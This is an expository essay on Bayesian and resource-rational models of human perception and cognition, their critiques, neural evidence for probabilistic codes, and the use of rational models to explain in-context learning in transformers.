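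In their 2012 reply to Bowers and Davis, Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater and two colleagues argued that experiments can refute a particular Bayesian model but not the Bayesian framework, just as they can't refute the general idea of modelling the mind with neural networks. They held that a framework should be judged by whether it leads to good models. This seems right, but it also means that a successful model lends only modest support to the general claim that the mind is Bayesian, and that each model has to be judged on its own priors and likelihoods.

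A 2013 critique in *Psychological Science* also charged researchers with selective reporting. People do well on some tasks and badly on closely related ones. For instance, they can judge fairly well whether a tower of blocks will fall, but many wrongly expect a ball that leaves a curved tube to keep curving. If researchers mostly publish models of the tasks people do well, the literature will exaggerate how rational people are. The critique also objected that some models assume people always choose the most probable answer, while others assume they choose each answer in proportion to its probability, and that whether a model fits can depend on which assumption researchers make.

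In a 2015 reply, Noah Goodman and colleagues said that they used Bayesian models to study what people know and infer, and did not claim that people are optimal at everything. They also defended the assumption that people choose in proportion to probability, which psychologists had long used in other kinds of model. This earlier use answers the charge that Bayesian researchers invented the assumption to rescue their models. Researchers still need to state the assumption in advance, especially as choosing in proportion to probability produces fewer correct answers than always choosing the most probable one.

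In these replies, the defenders claim to explain why behaviour takes the form it does. For example, students multiply the takings of a film but add years to a reign because the two quantities have different distributions. Most defenders deny inferring a particular mechanism from this, though their language is sometimes less careful. Griffiths and Tenenbaum wrote of people's "implicit probabilistic models", which a reader could easily take to mean a distribution stored in memory. They later suggested some mechanisms for such predictions in *Predicting the Future as Bayesian Inference* (2011), as steps towards a fuller account of the algorithm.

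### Sampling as a way to approximate Bayesian inference

Exact Bayesian inference is often impossible in practice. In Anderson's categorisation model, each hypothesis is a way of dividing the objects into groups. Ten objects can be divided in 115,975 ways, and twenty in more than 50 trillion. Statisticians deal with such problems by sampling: they draw a limited number of hypotheses with probabilities that at least approximately match the posterior. Several psychologists have proposed that people do something similar.

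Sampling explains why a person might give different answers to the same question, whereas a person who used exact inference to calculate the median of the posterior would give the same answer each time. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to guess the same facts twice and found that the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. We would expect this if each guess contained some independent error, as a sample does. But random noise added to a fixed answer would also partly average out, so the result does not prove that the guesses come from a posterior.

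The order in which people see the evidence can be more informative. In Anderson's model, the order of the objects does not affect the exact posterior. One sampling algorithm, the particle filter, keeps a few possible groupings and updates them as each object arrives. If it drops a grouping early, it may never recover it, so the first few objects have a lasting influence. Another algorithm, Gibbs sampling, keeps returning to earlier objects and reassigning them, which removes this influence if it runs for long enough. In 2010, Adam Sanborn and colleagues showed that a particle filter could reproduce order effects that psychologists had observed in people.

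This is evidence about mechanism, because the two algorithms approximate the same posterior but make different errors. It favours a process that handles objects one at a time and cannot easily revise earlier decisions. Many non-Bayesian learning procedures also have these properties, and the evidence does not distinguish them from a particle filter.

### Adding the cost of computation

Anderson's recipe for rational analysis told researchers to assume as little as possible about the cost of computation. Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in detail in 2020, makes this cost central. It asks which algorithm a mind with limited time and capacity should use. From the set of algorithms that the mind could run, the researcher selects the one with the highest value of

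expected benefit of the resulting behaviour − expected cost of the computation.

Suppose someone has to choose between two answers, and the evidence makes one of them 70% likely to be right. They would be right 70% of the time if they always chose that answer, but they can only draw samples from the posterior. If they draw one sample and choose that answer, they are right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If they draw three and choose the majority answer, they are right about 61% of the time.

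Vul and colleagues used calculations like these in 2014 to argue that deciding from very few samples, often just one, can be the best policy. If each sample takes a second and giving the answer takes another two, one sample yields about 11.6 correct answers a minute and three samples yield only 7.4, even though a larger share of the one-sample answers are wrong. If giving and acting on each answer takes a minute in total, three samples are slightly better, with about 35 correct answers an hour instead of 34.

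Researchers can test an explanation based on penalties for time and errors by changing those penalties. When people estimate a number, they often start from an initial guess and adjust it too little, a bias known as anchoring. Lieder and colleagues (2018) proposed that people stop adjusting early to save time. In two experiments, they varied the penalties for time and errors independently. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher, as the explanation predicts.

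A model that calculates the posterior without using time or effort would not explain this pattern. The results therefore suggest that people improve an estimate gradually and can stop at different points. They do not identify the steps, because any gradual method that responds to the same demands on time or effort would produce a similar pattern. The researcher also has to specify which algorithms the mind could run and how much time or effort each takes, and choosing these after seeing the data is open to the same objection as choosing the prior that way.

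### Testing the assumption that behaviour is optimal

A researcher who changes the prior whenever an optimal model fails never tests the assumption of optimality. Astronomers who worked with Newton's theory of gravity treated its failures as clues to something unknown, as Fleig-Goldstein recommends. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be and found Neptune there in 1846. They proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody could find it, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory. In both cases, astronomers could check the proposed explanation separately from the orbit it was meant to explain.

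The students' predictions about pharaohs' reigns had the right form but were too high. According to the historical records, β is about 9.3, so the best guess adds about 6.5 years to the reign so far. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suspected that students overestimated how long pharaohs ruled, perhaps because they were thinking of modern monarchs. To check this, they asked 35 other students how long a typical reign lasted. The median answer was 30 years, nearly twice the true figure, which implies a β of 17.9 and a best guess that adds about 12.4 years. With this prior, the model matched the original predictions closely.

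If the second group had given an accurate figure for a typical reign, a wrong prior could not have explained the high predictions, and the assumption of optimality would have been harder to defend. Their figure was inaccurate, which supported the claim that students made sensible predictions from a mistaken belief. But Mozer and colleagues drew the remembered reigns in their simulation from the same corrected distribution, and on a graph the simulation's predictions look much like those of the Bayesian model.

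## Perception experiments that test for internal priors and uncertainty

Griffiths and Tenenbaum took most of their priors from public records and had to assume how people come across a partial value. In a perception experiment, researchers can independently control how often each stimulus appears and how clear the evidence is. They can also record from an animal's neurons while it decides.

### Two standard fits

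In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a ridge that they could see, touch or both. They added noise to the visual display to make sight less reliable. If the errors of the two senses are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate weights each sense by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Suppose the estimate from sight is 52 mm with a variance of 1, and the estimate from touch is 57 mm with a variance of 4. The precisions are 1 and 0.25, so sight gets 80% of the weight and the best estimate is 53 mm. Its variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8, lower than that of either sense alone.

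Ernst and Banks measured the reliability of vision and touch separately and used the results to predict people's judgements when both senses were available. The predictions were close, and people relied more on touch as the visual display became noisier.

Two years later, Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert tested whether people could learn a new prior. Participants reached for a target without seeing their hand. A cursor represented the finger, but the experimenters shifted it sideways on each trial by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway through the movement, participants glimpsed the cursor, either clearly or with varying amounts of blur, or did not see it at all. Suppose someone sees a shift of 2 cm. If blur gives their visual estimate a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the prior and the evidence should get equal weight,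 and the best correction is 1.5 cm. If more blur raises the standard deviation to 1 cm, the evidence should get only 20% of the weight, and the best correction is 1.2 cm. Participants' corrections did move towards the average shift as the blur increased.

A system could learn near-optimal responses without representing any probabilities. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, describe a process that combines cues almost optimally but bears little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory. It learns from rewards which response to give to each stimulus, and builds a separate lookup table for each pairing of prior and evidence.

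Körding and Wolpert partly guarded against this possibility. They showed participants where their reach had ended only on trials with a clear view of the cursor, so nobody could learn the right response to a blurred cursor by trial and error during the experiment. But participants already had years of experience with blurred vision, and may have relied less on the blurred cursor merely out of habit.

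### Testing new combinations

Maloney and Mamassian proposed transfer tests as a stronger criterion. The experimenter trains a participant on some combinations of prior, evidence and payoff, then examines their first responses to a new combination of familiar parts.

Suppose the coin inspectors Ann and Ben are each right about the coins in their own factory, so that copying the flip is the best rule in both jobs. We train one person in both jobs and then give them Ben's coins, of which 75% are heads coins, with Ann's penalties, which make mislabelling a heads coin three times as bad as mislabelling a tails coin. After a flip that lands tails, the expected loss is about 0.57 for writing "heads" and 1.29 for writing "tails". They should now write "heads" even after tails, which was never right in training. Someone who knows the prior and the penalties separately can work this out immediately,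 but someone who has only learned to copy the flip will keep copying it until feedback corrects them.

Some studies of movement have found immediate adjustment of this kind. In 2003, Julia Trommershäuser, Maloney and Michael Landy asked people to touch a small target on a screen quickly while avoiding an overlapping area where a touch lost them points. People shifted their aim away from the penalty area by roughly the best amount given the scatter in their own movements, and showed no sign of learning the shift gradually.

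*Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020) describes Sato and Kording's 2014 test of transfer to a new prior. Participants first spent 400 trials locating targets drawn from a narrow or wide distribution, with either good or poor evidence on each trial. The distribution then changed width, and for the next 200 trials participants saw only one of the two kinds of evidence. When the other kind returned, without feedback, they immediately gave it a different weight from before. If they had been using a lookup table learned for that evidence under the old distribution, they would have given it the old weight.

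Kiryakova and colleagues tried a more complicated task. Their 26 participants looked for a hidden octopus, using a cloud of eight dots centred on average on its true position. White octopuses came from one distribution and black ones from another, and one distribution was wider. After 900 trials with tight and medium clouds, the experimenters added clouds twice as wide as the medium ones. The average position of eight dots has a variance one eighth that of a single dot, so we can calculate how much weight an ideal observer would give the dots instead of the prior:

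| Spread of the dots (standard deviation, % of screen width) | Narrow prior (1%) | Wide prior (2.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (tight) | 96% | 99% |
| 3 (medium) | 47% | 85% |
| 6 (wide, new) | 18% | 58% |

With the narrow prior, the weight participants gave the clouds should have dropped from 47% to 18% as soon as the wide clouds appeared. But they did not give the new clouds significantly less weight than the medium ones. In a second experiment, Kiryakova and colleagues told participants that one kind of octopus varied more in position than the other. These participants gave the new clouds less weight, but still far more than they should have.

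A third group saw all three kinds of cloud from the start, with feedback, and their weights were also far from ideal. People may therefore have struggled to learn two priors at once, whether or not they represent probabilities, so the first group's results don't show that they had only learned a table. A model that weighted the dots only by people's internal noise in using them, and not by how misleading the dots themselves could be, explained much of the error.

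### Swapping priors and costs that call for the same behaviour

Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, used the trade-off between prior and cost as a test. They switched people between two metamers, their term for different pairs of prior and cost that make the same behaviour optimal. Ann's and Ben's jobs are an example.

Suppose Ann's factory changes to Ben's coins and Ben's penalties without telling her. If Ann has learned only to copy the flip, copying still works and she has no reason to change. If she keeps separate estimates of the prior and the penalties, she has to revise both, possibly at different speeds. If she notices the extra heads coins first, she will combine Ben's prior with her old penalties and write "heads" after every flip until she has also learned the new penalties. She will then go back to copying. A temporary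 change in behaviour, when the best behaviour has stayed the same, is therefore evidence that she keeps separate internal estimates. The absence of a change is weaker evidence that she doesn't, because she could have separate estimates and still copy the flip throughout, for example if she learned the penalties first.

Sohn and Jazayeri applied the method to two tasks that researchers had already explained with Bayesian models. The results supported the Bayesian strategy when people reproduced time intervals, but not when they corrected for a cursor that moved at an angle to their hand's movement. The success of Bayesian models on both tasks had not revealed this difference.

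### Heuristics that also transfer

Even immediate transfer does not show that someone represents a probability distribution. Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, give the example of judging the speed of an approaching car. Suppose you know the usual speed on this road, and a number a increases with your uncertainty about what you see. You could estimate the speed as

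a/(1 + a) × usual speed + 1/(1 + a) × measured speed.

Anyone who trusts poor evidence less could naturally think of this rule without knowing probability theory. It also gives exactly the Bayesian answer if the prior is normal with variance 1 and the measurement error is normal with variance a. Someone who used it in the octopus task could adjust to a wider cloud immediately.

Lippl and colleagues therefore recommend tests that require people to use their uncertainty in a new kind of calculation. Suppose a person learns that a payment depends on the square of a length, and practises only with lengths they can see clearly. They then see a blurred line and estimate its length as 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The expected square is 10² + 3² = 109, not 100. If the person has a distribution over lengths and can average the new function over it, they should answer 109 without further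 training. We have no reason to expect that answer from someone who has only a best guess and a habit of distrusting blur.

A similar test uses rewards. People first judge the tilt of a pattern and can choose a smaller, certain reward when they are unsure. Researchers fit a Bayesian model to these choices, then change the rewards so that one correct answer pays more than the other. Flexible fitting is unlikely to explain the model's success if it predicts how people respond to the new rewards at levels of uncertainty they have not practised with those rewards. *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* also uses several tasks. It narrows down the possible priors and sensory noise from judgements about single sights and sounds, then models how people combine sight and hearing.

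### Decoding uncertainty from a monkey's visual cortex

Neural recordings might show whether the brain tracks its own uncertainty. In 2020, Edgar Walker and colleagues reported an experiment in which two macaques had to decide which of two normal distributions each pattern's tilt came from. The distributions had the same mean, but their standard deviations were 3 and 15 degrees.

Uncertainty matters in this task because it changes the best dividing line. An observer who measured tilt perfectly should choose the narrow distribution for any tilt within about 5.5 degrees of the mean. If measurement errors have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the line moves out to about 8.9 degrees, because patterns from the narrow distribution will often seem more tilted than they are. With a standard deviation of 10 degrees, it moves to about 13.4 degrees.

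Walker and colleagues recorded activity in monkeys' primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process most visual input. They trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity on each trial into a likelihood for every possible tilt of the image, and used the width of the likelihood as a measure of uncertainty. This measure varied even among trials with the same image contrast, and a model that used it predicted the monkeys' choices better than one with a fixed uncertainty for each contrast.

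The result links uncertainty in the brain to behaviour, which a decoder alone could not do. Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Does the Brain Compute with Probabilities?* that anyone can apply Bayes' rule to activity in the retina, so that activity already contains information about probabilities. For the activity to represent probabilities, later stages have to use it consistently with the rules of probability.

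Lippl and colleagues object that the neurons might represent contrast instead of uncertainty. The contrast a monkey perceives can vary from trial to trial even when the actual contrast doesn't. If V1 represented perceived contrast and a later area used it to estimate how reliable the tilt information was, researchers could decode uncertainty from V1 and predict choices even if V1 didn't represent uncertainty itself.

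To separate uncertainty from contrast, an experimenter could make tilt equally uncertain in different ways, such as by lowering the contrast of some images and adding noise to others. Neurons that represent uncertainty rather than contrast should respond in the same way to both. When experimenters manipulated uncertainty in two ways, one measure of activity in macaque visual cortex, the variability of a neuron's overall responsiveness, rose with uncertainty in roughly the same way for both. This is better evidence of a signal for uncertainty in general, although it does not show how later areas use the signal.

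Recordings can also suggest what form a prior takes. In *Bayesian Computation through Cortical Latent Dynamics*, Sohn, Narain and colleagues (2019) recorded from the frontal cortex of monkeys that measured and reproduced time intervals. The intervals ranged from 480 to 800 milliseconds in one condition and from 800 to 1,200 in another. As an interval passed, the combined activity of the neurons followed a curved path. The ends of a curved path lie closer together when projected onto a straight line. If later processing estimates time from such a projection, the estimates shift towards the middle of the range, as they would with a Bayesian prior. Artificial networks trained on the task developed a similar curve. On this account, the prior is built into the shape of the activity that measures time, so an experimenter looking for a separate list of probable intervals might not find one, even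 though the monkeys' estimates depended on the range.

### Population codes and sampling

If neurons represent probabilities, one way they could do so is with a probabilistic population code, in which weighted sums of firing rates give the parameters of a distribution on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying probabilities then only requires adding activity. For a normal distribution, the parameters are the precision and the mean times the precision. In the ridge example, these are 1 and 52 for sight, and 0.25 and 14.25 for touch. Adding them gives 1.25 and 66.25, and dividing the second by the first gives the best estimate of 53 mm. A population that adds its inputs could therefore combine the senses correctly without calculating a weight for each sense.

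In a sampling code, neural activity represents one possible state of the world at each moment, and it represents more probable states more often. Gergő Orbán and colleagues (2016) developed a sampling theory in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*. Its main prediction is that the variability of a neuron's responses, rather than their average, encodes uncertainty. In a third proposal, the distributed distributional code, each neuron's firing rate is the probability-weighted average of its usual responses to all the possible states.

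These proposals seem to make different predictions, but each prediction also depends on what the neurons represent. Many V1 neurons respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. When contrast rises, and the angle becomes more certain, a neuron's responses to all angles increase by about the same factor. This seems to rule out V1 holding samples of the angle, because each neuron would then respond to a narrower range of angles instead. But Haefner and colleagues explain that sampling predicts roughly the observed increase if V1 holds samples of how strongly various small patterns are present in the image. They also explain that an experimenter who analysed the same activity in terms of angles would take it for a population code.

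Haefner and colleagues, who include supporters of rival codes, conclude that all three codes can explain most of the existing data, at least qualitatively. A possible exception, they say, is that V1 activity in adult ferrets in complete darkness closely resembles the average activity while the animals watch natural scenes. If darkness provides no evidence, the posterior in darkness equals the prior. The average posterior over many natural scenes should also equal the prior. Sampling therefore directly predicts that the two patterns of activity will match, while the other codes have more trouble explaining the match. The decoded uncertainty in Walker and colleagues' experiment does not favour any of the codes, because each predicts some link between trial-to-trial activity and choices.

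Interventions might be more decisive. According to Haefner and colleagues, sampling predicts that cooling or switching off one visual area would make activity in connected areas less variable, while population codes predict that it would lower their average activity. More recent recordings have added evidence but not resolved the dispute. *Relating natural image statistics to patterns of response covariability*, for instance, reports that shared variability among V1 neurons in macaques changes with the surroundings of an image and encodes uncertainty about natural scenes. Haefner (2025), in *Metamers and Mixtures*, still considers it unclear whether Bayesian models can explain neural activity, however well they explain behaviour. Researchers could test what the neurons represent before testing which code they use. Some pairs of different images lead to the same posterior under a given model,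 so neurons that represent this posterior should respond to both images in the same way, whatever the code.

### Near-optimal networks with no probabilistic training

In 2017, Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma trained ordinary artificial neural networks on nine tasks from perception research, including cue combination. The inputs imitated noisy neurons, with stronger activity when the evidence was more reliable. After each trial, the networks received the correct answer, but not the reliability of the evidence or the posterior. They still learned to give near-optimal answers, close to those of a Bayesian model.

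If training penalises squared error, the best answer is the posterior mean, as it was for the film predictions, so any sufficiently flexible network that learns well enough will approximate it. The network's weights will reflect the prior because the training examples did. Some of the networks also handled combinations of reliability that were absent from their training, so success with new evidence does not require a special mechanism for handling probabilities.

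Orhan and Ma's networks did contain information about uncertainty, since the number of active units in their middle layer varied with the width of the posterior. This could support the view that near-optimal systems tend to develop some internal measure of uncertainty, because they need to weight evidence by its reliability. But unlike the grid machine, the networks had no prior that an experimenter could replace, so they would have needed more training if the distribution of stimuli had changed. Near-optimal behaviour therefore does not establish whether a system stores its prior separately, or whether it could use its uncertainty for anything except the task it has practised.

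### Realists, instrumentalists and Block

Philosophers disagree about how literally to take Bayesian models of perception. Michael Rescorla, a realist, holds that when a Bayesian model explains perception well, we have good reason to think that the perceptual system has states that roughly match the model's prior and posterior, and that it moves between them roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

One of the best cases for this view is a 2004 experiment by Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Ernst. People usually assume that light comes from above, so they see a disc brighter at the top as a bump and one brighter at the bottom as a hollow. In the experiment, people touched shapes that were consistent with light from a different direction. Their later judgements of shape shifted accordingly, and so did their judgements of lightness in a different task they had not practised. A realist can explain both shifts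 by a change in one internal assumption about light. If each task had its own learned responses, we would not expect practice at one to alter the other. The experiment does not show that the assumption takes the form of a probability distribution, since a single preferred direction might produce the same shifts.

In 2012, Matteo Colombo and Peggy Seriès argued for instrumentalism about Bayesian models of cue combination. They held that the models are useful for describing and predicting behaviour, but that their success is no reason to think that the brain carries out Bayesian inference. That conclusion would require evidence about the mechanism. They were judging the evidence available at the time, so an instrumentalist of this kind could accept new findings. For example, the results on interval timing support realism about that task, while caution is still warranted for the rotated cursor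 task, given its results.

Ned Block doubts that perception needs to represent probabilities, even if Bayesian models of it are correct. Neurons that respond most to vertical motion also respond somewhat to horizontal motion. If this activity represented a spread of probabilities, we might expect vertical motion to look slightly horizontal, but in good viewing conditions it doesn't. Block argued in 2018 that the best Bayesian account of such cases does not require probabilistic representation. For instance, several representations might be active to different degrees and compete until one wins, without any of them representing a probability.

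A defender of internal probabilities can reply that people may consciously experience only the outcome of a probabilistic process. The dispute could also become merely verbal if degrees of activation did everything that probabilities would do. Lippl and colleagues' tests offer a way to avoid this. If activations only determine which candidate wins, there is no reason to expect someone to answer 109 when the payment depends on the square of a blurred length.

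Confidence provides another test, since an ideal observer would use the prior both to interpret a stimulus and to judge how likely that interpretation is to be right. Goris describes an experiment on whether people do this in a 2026 conference abstract, *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information*. As the title indicates, people seem not to use the prior when they judge their confidence. If they do use it to decide what they see, they resemble Wu's system B, which used its posterior for one kind of response and not for another. A realist could still say that they represent the prior, but would have to add that only some of their judgements use it.

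## Rational models fitted to the behaviour of neural networks

Orhan and Ma trained each of their networks on a single task. Large language models, which learn to continue text, can also pick up a new task from examples in their input. If the input lists several English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model usually gives the French translation, even though its weights do not change. Researchers call this in-context learning, and several groups have fitted rational models to it, much as psychologists did with people. Small networks have an advantage over people as subjects because researchers choose the training data and therefore know the correct prior.

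### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a language model treats a list of examples like the opening of a document. A long document usually keeps to one subject and format, so a network can predict later words better if it infers the subject and format from earlier words. Xie and colleagues call such a hidden property a latent concept. In the translation example, the hypotheses are the kinds of document that might begin with these examples, and pairs of English and French words make a bilingual word list far more probable than a recipe.

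They tested the idea on an artificial language, using transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and LSTMs, an older type. A transformer has direct access to every earlier word in its input, while an LSTM reads one word at a time and keeps what it needs in a memory of fixed size. Both learned in context, so the ability to do so is not evidence of one particular mechanism.

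### Why training favours Bayesian predictions

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A network's loss is −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose each training sequence consists of flips of a different coin, with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among sequences that begin with seven heads in ten flips, the next flip is heads in two thirds, as Laplace's rule implies. A network therefore minimises its average loss on that flip by giving heads a probability of 2/3, which yields a loss of 0.918 bits. A probability of 0.7 yields 0.922 bits, and 0.5 yields 1 bit.

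Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, state the general result. If B is the Bayesian predictor with the correct prior and Q is any predictor, then

expected loss of Q = expected loss of B + average divergence of Q from B.

The divergence is zero if Q always makes the same predictions as B, and positive otherwise. Training that lowers the loss therefore brings a network's outputs closer to B's. The grid, the counters and the lookup table would all have the same loss, though some may be easier for a given network to learn.

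Feder and Urbanke trained one small transformer on coins with evenly spread biases and another on coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, like those from the factory. On new coins like the factory's, the second network's total loss over 256 flips was 2.293 bits lower than the first's. The losses of the two corresponding Bayesian predictors differed by 2.290 bits.

They also used Bayesian models to predict what would happen under conditions absent from the networks' training. In one test, each token stood for a pair of symbols, each following its own rules, and they changed the rules for one or both symbols partway through a sequence. The Bayesian model implies that changing both should add twice as much loss as changing one, or 0.345 bits per token at the point where they measured it. The transformer's added loss was 0.350 bits per token. But Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor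 that treats the two symbols separately and in the same way would show this doubling. They add that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior.

Smaller networks sometimes matched a different Bayesian model. In a harder version of the task, the code that turned pairs into tokens was hidden and changed with every sequence. After about a thousand tokens, the best Bayesian predictor had an excess loss of 0.038 bits per token compared with a predictor given all the rules. The excess was 0.124 bits for a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. Two-layer transformers had excesses of 0.143 and 0.134 bits, so they behaved roughly as if the pairs did not exist. Eight-layer transformers with more training had an excess of only 0.040 bits. A researcher who compared the two-layer transformers only with the Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs would have found a fairly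 good fit, even though that predictor leaves out part of the data's structure.

### Errors that the training task predicts

Knowing what a network learned to do can also help researchers predict its mistakes. A system that learned to predict text should be biased towards common text, even when a question has only one right answer. Ku and colleagues describe how R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested this prediction on GPT-4. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often. It decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when the answer was a probable sentence, and 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

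Bayes' rule shows how a prior could cause such errors. The prior would make no difference if the count were perfect, because every wrong answer would have a likelihood of zero. But if an imprecise count makes 29 only one and a half times as likely as 30, and 30 is four times as common in text, the posterior favours 30 by about 2.7 to 1. This explains why the errors go in one direction, but it doesn't show how GPT-4 counted, since any imprecise method with a preference for common numbers would make similar mistakes.

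The figures are now out of date. In late 2024, McCoy and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, did much better on such tasks but was still somewhat more accurate when the answer was probable.

### Memorising and generalising predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, applied rational analysis to the whole course of a network's training. In one of their tasks, a small transformer sees the colours of balls drawn with replacement from an urn and predicts the next colour. The researchers first create D urns, each with a random mixture of colours, and draw every training sequence from one of them.

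They compared the transformer with two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that the balls come from one of the D training urns. It weights each urn by how well it explains the draws so far and averages their predictions. The generalising predictor assumes that every possible mixture of colours is equally probable. If there are m colours, and colour k has come up n_k times in n draws, it gives that colour a probability of

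(n_k + 1)/(n + m).

With two colours, the generalising predictor follows Laplace's rule. If the training set contained just two urns, one with 20% red balls and the other with 80%, then after seven reds in ten draws the generalising predictor would assign a probability of 0.667 to the next ball being red, and the memorising predictor would assign 0.798, as for the factory's coins.

The transformers behaved like the memorising predictor when there were few urns but like the generalising predictor when there were many, even though the memorising predictor has the lower loss on the training urns. For numbers in between, they first resembled the generalising predictor and then, with more training, shifted to the memorising one. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern in a regression task, where the network infers a linear rule from examples, and in a classification task.

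They explain the pattern by treating training as a choice between the two predictors according to Bayes' rule. After N steps of training, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the memorising predictor is

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

ΔL is the amount by which the memorising predictor's average loss on the training data is lower than the generalising predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. To estimate them, the researchers compressed the computer code and data that each predictor needs and measured the size of the result in bits. The memorising predictor needs a list of all the urns, so K_M grows with D. The parameter α allows evidence to build up more slowly than in proportion to the number of steps, β adjusts how much complexity counts, and γ scales the effect of the loss. The odds give the memorising predictor a weight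 w = 1/(1 + e^(−η)), and the formula for the network's output is

w × memorising prediction + (1 − w) × generalising prediction.

With invented values of α = 0.5, γΔL = 0.02 and a complexity term of 4, η after 10,000 steps is 0.02 × 100 − 4 = −2, and the memorising predictor has a weight of 12%. The weight reaches 50% after 40,000 steps and 88% after 90,000. If more urns doubled the complexity term to 8, the weight would not reach 50% until 160,000 steps, four times as late. The two predictors also give more similar answers when there are more urns, which makes ΔL smaller and delays the shift further.

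This led to the new prediction that the time before a network shifts to memorising grows faster than linearly with the number of urns. Experiments with up to 10 million training steps broadly confirmed this, although the last two shifts deviated from the predicted curve.

The formula also fitted the networks' individual predictions closely. In each experimental condition, Wurgaft and colleagues trained 11 networks, fitted the three parameters α, β and γ to 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and tested the formula on the rest. Over 72 conditions, the mean R², the share of variation that the formula explains, was 0.97 for regression. Mean agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns. The fits did not use the networks' weights. A previous method fitted a separate mixing weight to every combination, which would have required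 more than 900 parameters in many of these conditions, so excessive flexibility is a much weaker objection here than it is to some Bayesian models of people.

The fit needed some adjustments. Wurgaft and colleagues left out the start of training, when a network resembles neither predictor. In three classification conditions, the two predictors were about equally complex by their measure, which did not match the networks' strong preference for memorising small sets of items, so they multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five. Some networks also stopped partway towards the memorising predictor, although the formula implied that they should keep approaching it. Reducing the size of the training steps over time corrected this in some runs but not others.

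### Whether the network contains two predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues believe the predictive power of their model "corroborates its faithfulness". This predictive power supports their account of why training produces one kind of behaviour or the other, because three parameters covered many networks and the formula led to a successful new prediction. It gives much less support to the idea that a network contains a memorising predictor, a generalising predictor and a mixing weight.

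The mixing weight depends on how long the network has trained and on how many urns it has seen, so it is constant once training stops. A network with a weight of 50% could compute both predictions and average them, but it could also compute something in between directly. In the example with two urns, the average of 0.798 and 0.667 is 0.732. Now consider a single Bayesian predictor whose prior for the share of red balls, θ, is proportional to

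θ⁷(1 − θ) + θ(1 − θ)⁷.

This prior has one broad hump at low values of θ and another at high values. After seven red balls in ten, it gives a prediction of 0.730 without a second predictor or a mixing weight. If the humps began wide and narrowed around 0.2 and 0.8 during training, the network would also shift from generalising to memorising.

More observations could distinguish these two accounts. After ten red balls in ten draws, the average of the two predictors is 0.858, while the single predictor gives 0.900. Wurgaft and colleagues showed that removing any of the three parameters made their formula fit worse, but this does not test it against a different kind of formula. No test of outputs alone could distinguish a network that averages two predictions from one that calculates the same average in fewer steps.

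They acknowledge that they do not explain how a network weights the two solutions, and they suggest examining its internal circuits. In earlier work on classification, networks generalised using "induction heads", parts that find an earlier occurrence of an item and copy what came after it. These became less important as the networks shifted to memorising. But the one-layer transformers in the urn task made the same shift without developing induction heads. The same functional-level explanation therefore covers networks with different mechanisms.

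### Departures from Bayesian prediction

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) made the first detailed study of the shift from memorising to generalising, using regression tasks, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Once the number of training tasks passed a threshold, their transformers behaved like ridge regression, a standard statistical method and the generalising predictor for this problem. The researchers called this behaviour non-Bayesian because the optimal predictor for the networks' training data was the memorising one.

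Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the behaviour is approximately Bayesian if we include a prior preference for simple predictors. The two groups largely agree about the outputs but disagree about which prior to compare them with. Changing the prior after a failure can protect any Bayesian model, including models of people. Measuring complexity separately, by compression, makes the reply easier to test, but the factor of five weakens this defence.

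One disagreement does concern the outputs. Raventós and colleagues held that, above the threshold, longer training only brings a network closer to the generalising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues found that their networks moved closer to both predictors and approached the memorising one faster.

Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes (2024) used a test that does not require choosing a prior. If the order of the observations carries no information, a Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions they might make after the next observation. This is the martingale property. After seven heads in ten flips, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 2/3. Another head would raise the prediction to 9/13 and a tail would lower it to 8/13, so the average is 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3. By contrast, a gambler who expects each flip to differ from the last might give heads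 a probability of 0.4 after a head and 0.6 after a tail. After a head, the average of their next predictions is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, which differs from their current prediction of 0.4.

Falck and colleagues reported that large language models violated the martingale property. A violation is evidence against exact Bayesian prediction with any prior, provided that the order of the data doesn't matter. Satisfying the property would be weaker evidence for Bayesian prediction, because a machine that predicts heads at the frequency observed so far also satisfies it after the first coin flip.

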